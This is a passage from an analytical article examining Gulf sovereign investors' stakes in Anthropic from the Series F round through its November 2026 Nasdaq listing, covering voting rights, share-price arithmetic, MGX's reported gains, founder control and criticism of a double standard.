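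It is harder to work out whether QIA could vote its shares, because Anthropic had sold both voting and non-voting preferred stock. Amazon's accounts for mid-2026, quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, still described its holding as "nonvoting preferred stock". Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed just before the listing, divided the company's main ordinary shares into Class A, with one vote each, and Class N, with none. It described the holders of Class N as "primarily strategic business partners".

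That description fits Amazon and Google better than a fund that only wanted a return. So QIA's shares may well have carried votes, though this is a guess based on a document written more than a year after the round. If they did, QIA's percentage of the votes would have been somewhat higher than its percentage of the company, because some other shares had no votes. With a stake of about 1%, it would still have had little effect on stockholder decisions.

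An investor's access to information could matter more than its votes. Rijo reports that Anthropic filed an investors' rights agreement with its prospectus. Companies commonly use such agreements to promise larger shareholders regular financial reports and a chance to buy into later rounds. Financial reports would be consistent with a purely financial investment. Private briefings on unreleased models or data centre plans would be much harder to reconcile with one, but there is no public evidence that QIA received any.

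The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a government body, can review foreign investments for national security risks. It can examine even a small stake in a company with sensitive technology if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information or a say in certain decisions. A small stake with none of these usually falls outside its powers, so QIA's investment may not have needed a review if it met Amodei's condition. The committee keeps its cases confidential, so a review could have taken place even though none was announced.

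## Gulf investors and Anthropic from the round to the November 2026 listing

Anthropic raised money three more times between the Series F and the end of November 2026, and a Gulf fund bought shares each time. In February 2026 it raised $30 billion in its Series G at a valuation of $380 billion. MGX co-led that round and already owned some Anthropic shares, as Varghese (2026) reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. In its announcement, Anthropic also listed QIA among the significant investors.

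Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion in its Series H in May (Anthropic, 2026). Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led the round. MGX took part, and so did QIA, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November at $83 each, and MGX bought more in the offering.

Sheikh Tahnoun, the Emirati national security adviser, chairs MGX, which G42 and Mubadala launched in 2024. Besides its stake in Anthropic, MGX owns parts of OpenAI and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). It co-led a $122 billion round for OpenAI, its fifth follow-on investment in the company, and joined a $20 billion round for xAI. An investor in all three companies profits whichever of them does best, so it has little reason to push Anthropic to beat the others, but it might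 learn private information about all three.

QIA has also backed xAI. Semafor mentions Saudi money only in connection with xAI, through Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund.

### What a Series F share became worth

According to Forge, the main share price rose about 4.2-fold, from $140.97 in the Series F to $589.01 in the Series H. The valuation rose 5.3-fold because the number of shares also grew. Dividing each valuation by its share price gives about 1.30 billion shares in September 2025 and 1.64 billion in May 2026, an increase of 26%.

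The Series G and H would explain about two thirds of the extra shares if every buyer had paid the main price. The rest probably went to employees and to lenders whose notes converted into cheap shares. An investor who owned 1% of Anthropic after the Series F and bought no more shares would have owned about 0.79% after the Series H.

Anthropic replaced each ordinary share with ten on 17 September 2026, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026), a notice on a Chinese financial site. Earlier prices therefore have to be divided by ten before they are compared with the listing price. Without this adjustment, Series F investors would appear to have taken a heavy loss.

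| | Price at the time | Price after adjusting for the split | Value of $1 billion invested in the Series F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series F, September 2025 | $140.97 | $14.10 | $1.0 billion |
| Series H, May 2026 | $589.01 | $58.90 | $4.2 billion |
| Listing price, November 2026 | $83.00 | $83.00 | $5.9 billion |
| Close of the first day's trading | $97.17 | $97.17 | $6.9 billion |

Preferred shares normally convert into ordinary ones when a company lists, which ends the investors' right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders. Series F investors were giving up very little, because their shares were worth nearly six times what they had paid.

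Press reports disagree about Anthropic's value at the listing. AP's *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put it at $1.5 trillion. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, put it at $1.27 trillion at the end of the first day, even though the share price was by then 17% higher. The lower figure probably includes only existing shares, while the higher one also includes shares that Anthropic had promised to employees and others.

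The holdings of Amazon and Google fit this explanation. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, puts them at 28% of the company, worth over $300 billion at the listing price. That implies a total value of roughly $1.1 trillion, and adding 17% brings it close to Cameron's figure. Because the Series F valuation of $183 billion included promised shares, it is better compared with $1.5 trillion, which is about eight times as much.

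### How MGX could have gained $20 billion

An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the fund had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic shares at the first day's closing price. Yet nine months earlier, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) had reported that MGX was in talks to invest "hundreds of millions of dollars" in the Series G.

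An investment of that size could not have produced the gain. Anthropic had between 1.4 billion and 1.5 billion shares when it was worth $380 billion, so a Series G share cost about $260, or $26 after the split. By the first day's close, $1 billion of Series G stock would have gained about $2.7 billion. To gain $20 billion that way, MGX would have needed to invest more than $7 billion, about a quarter of the round. Series H shares had gained only 65%, and shares sold in the listing had gained 17%.

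Most of the gain may instead come from FTX's old shares. ATIC, the company linked to Mubadala, agreed in 2024 to buy 16.6 million of them at $30 each, or $0.5 billion in total. After the split, they would be 166 million shares, worth $16.1 billion at the first day's close. If MGX had taken over that holding, it would explain all but about $4.4 billion of MGX's gain. Investments of $1 billion in the Series G and $2.5 billion in the Series H would explain nearly all of the rest.

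This fits with the stake that MGX held before the Series G, and Mubadala is one of its founders. But there is no public record of a transfer. Three days before the listing, Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, still described the buyer of the FTX shares as a vehicle linked to Mubadala and did not mention MGX. (The article also says that Jane Street spent $1.34 billion on its shares. That is roughly what FTX's estate received for its whole stake, and the court documents put Jane Street's part at about $100 million.)

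MGX may instead have invested much more than Bloomberg expected. The talks were not final when Bloomberg reported them, and the round grew from just over $20 billion to $30 billion. A few hundred million dollars would be a small contribution from a co-lead. If MGX did invest much more and ATIC kept its shares, those shares would come on top of the $20 billion, and Abu Dhabi's combined gain would be about $36 billion.

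### What became of the memo's expectations

Amodei guessed in July 2025 that Gulf investors would provide many billions of dollars without conditions. They probably provided billions, though the amounts are not public. If MGX has the FTX shares, its later purchases probably came to a few billion dollars; if it does not, it must have spent more. QIA's investments in the Series F, G and H would add to that total.

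It is harder to establish that the money came without conditions, since a side agreement could stay private. But Anthropic's public position did not soften. In May 2026, three months after the Series G, it published a policy paper that The Intercept described as a full embrace of "data center nationalism". If Abu Dhabi asked Anthropic to stop arguing for keeping AI infrastructure in America and allied countries, the company evidently did not comply.

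Varghese's overview of MGX's projects also mentions no Anthropic data centre, but a short newspaper article could easily leave one out. The projects it covers give an idea of what a Gulf investor can offer besides cash. MGX, the French state investment bank Bpifrance and the French AI developer Mistral plan to build up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in France, and Mistral will get priority access. MGX and its partners have also bought Aligned Data Centers, an American company.

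Neither project is in the Gulf, so Amodei's objection to large training clusters there would not cover them. A Gulf government cannot seize machines in Texas as it could machines in its own country. But the owner of a data centre can decide whom to rent to and at what price, so Amodei's worry about leverage would apply if Anthropic came to depend on data centres that a Gulf fund owned.

His claim that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without Gulf capital has held up worst. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. If Gulf funds had supplied $15 billion of the money raised, which is probably too high an estimate, Anthropic would still have had $116 billion without them, even if nobody had taken their place.

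Other investors would very likely have taken their place. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as the listing offered, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Varghese's newspaper, Gulf News. 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026) reports that the $81.3 billion offering was the largest in history, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion in June, and that Anthropic raised another $26 billion in a simultaneous private share sale.

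Gulf money is small compared with both what Anthropic has and what it owes. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company has committed itself to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion in all. Even if Anthropic needs all its cash to meet these commitments, a few billion dollars from the Gulf would cover only a small part of them.

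None of this was clear when Amodei wrote the memo. Anthropic then expected to lose about $3 billion over the year. By Mowshowitz's account, it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Its third-quarter revenue reached about $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. A company growing more slowly might have needed every investor it could find. But Anthropic knew far more about its prospects by the Series G, and it still let MGX co-lead the round.

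Amodei conceded one drawback, that the investment would enrich authoritarian rulers, and it turned out larger than he could have expected. If QIA put $1 billion into the Series F, its gain at the listing price was $4.9 billion, or about 1% of the $524 billion fund. MGX's $20 billion gain was much larger relative to its first fund, which raised $49 billion in all. Part of that gain would have gone to Abu Dhabi even if Anthropic had turned MGX away, because ATIC had bought its Anthropic shares before the memo.

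### Who controls Anthropic after the listing

The listing gave Anthropic's founders firm control over most stockholder votes. Anthropic describes five main kinds of share in the last version of its prospectus before the sale:

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public and most other investors | One per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them |
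| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |

The board had reached seven directors in April, so the Trust's majority means at least four of them. Through a single Class F share, the founders decide the election of the rest and other matters that go to stockholders generally. The share entitles them to no part of the company's profits. As Mowshowitz points out, the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they vote together. The Trust gains power once enough founders have left.

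Gulf funds hold at least some voting shares. Anthropic offered only Class A stock in the listing, so the shares MGX bought there carry votes. QIA's shares and MGX's older ones are probably Class A too, since neither fund is a strategic partner. It is less certain that the FTX shares carry votes, because they probably had none in 2024.

MGX's votes hardly matter, though. If MGX owned 250 million shares, worth about $24 billion at the first day's close and enough to allow for a $20 billion gain, it would hold about 1.9% of the roughly 13 billion shares. Excluding Amazon's and Google's 28%, which is mostly non-voting, MGX would have 2.7% of the Class A shares. All Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote, so MGX would have about 1.3%, and the founders would win even if every other Class A holder voted with MGX.

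### Influence without votes

Amodei worried about the "soft power" of investors who might join future rounds, whether or not they had votes. MGX has been such an investor, returning for the Series G, the Series H and the listing.

Founder control does not protect against soft power, because it stops an investor from outvoting the founders but not from persuading them. In one respect it makes persuasion easier, since a fund that wants a favour has to win over only a handful of people. Those people may also care about the share price, good relations with the Emirati government and the chance of cheap computing.

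How easily the founders can refuse depends mostly on how much they need the fund, and they need it less now that Anthropic can sell shares to anyone with a brokerage account. When investors want seven times as many shares as a company is selling, a large fund also has more reason to please the company than the company has to please the fund, because the company has a say in who gets the shares. This could change if AI shares fell sharply while Anthropic still had hundreds of billions of dollars in leases to pay. A state fund willing to invest then would have far more influence than the same number of shares gives it today.

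The Emirates seem to want more than a financial return. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that an Emirati delegation was seeking closer ties with American companies at the time of the listing. Most governments do this, and there is nothing improper in it, but an investor with wider aims may ask for things that an ordinary pension fund would not.

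### The charge of a double standard

The Intercept criticized Anthropic in June 2026, days after the Series H, over the company's May policy paper. In it, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in developing AI or face an era of "authoritarian AI", and accused the Chinese Communist Party of using AI to censor speech, repress dissidents and hack governments and companies. The paper did not mention that Abu Dhabi, which The Intercept calls a repressive dictatorship, owned part of Anthropic. The Intercept concluded that the company was as "ethically flexible" as its competitors.

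The memo's supply-chain argument answers part of this charge, since a stake of about 2% in an American company does not help the Emirates overtake the democracies in AI. But the paper also argued from China's treatment of its own citizens, and Abu Dhabi is open to some of the same accusations.

Anthropic's rules for customers raise the same problem. Days after announcing the Series F, it barred companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where it does not offer Claude, such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates. Anthropic reasoned that governments like China's can legally force companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that Chinese companies could use Claude to advance their country's military and AI industry.

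In one way this rule supports the company's position, because it treats small stakes as harmless for Anthropic's customers, as Anthropic does for itself. The threshold is majority ownership, so a customer 40% owned by a Chinese company could still buy Claude.

Anthropic's reasons for the rule are more awkward, because they seem to apply to G42 as well. If a government's power over a company makes that company an unsafe customer, G42 should be a concern, since the UAE's national security adviser chairs it. Yet The Intercept found signs that G42's staff had access to Anthropic's tools. In practice, Anthropic seems to distinguish between America's main rival and a friendly state that relies on American chips. That is a defensible basis for policy, and the US government draws a similar line. But this principle is narrower than opposition to authoritarian AI, which is how Anthropic described its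 position.

Anthropic declined to comment to The Intercept, so the memo remains the fullest defence of its decision. MGX has offered a partial defence, saying that the Series H would pay for "continued investment in safety and interpretability research" as well as more computing. It may well, but Anthropic could have paid for the same research with other investors' money. MGX's statement also doesn't explain why the policy paper left MGX out. Anthropic could have disclosed the investment in a sentence and explained why it thought a small stake was harmless.
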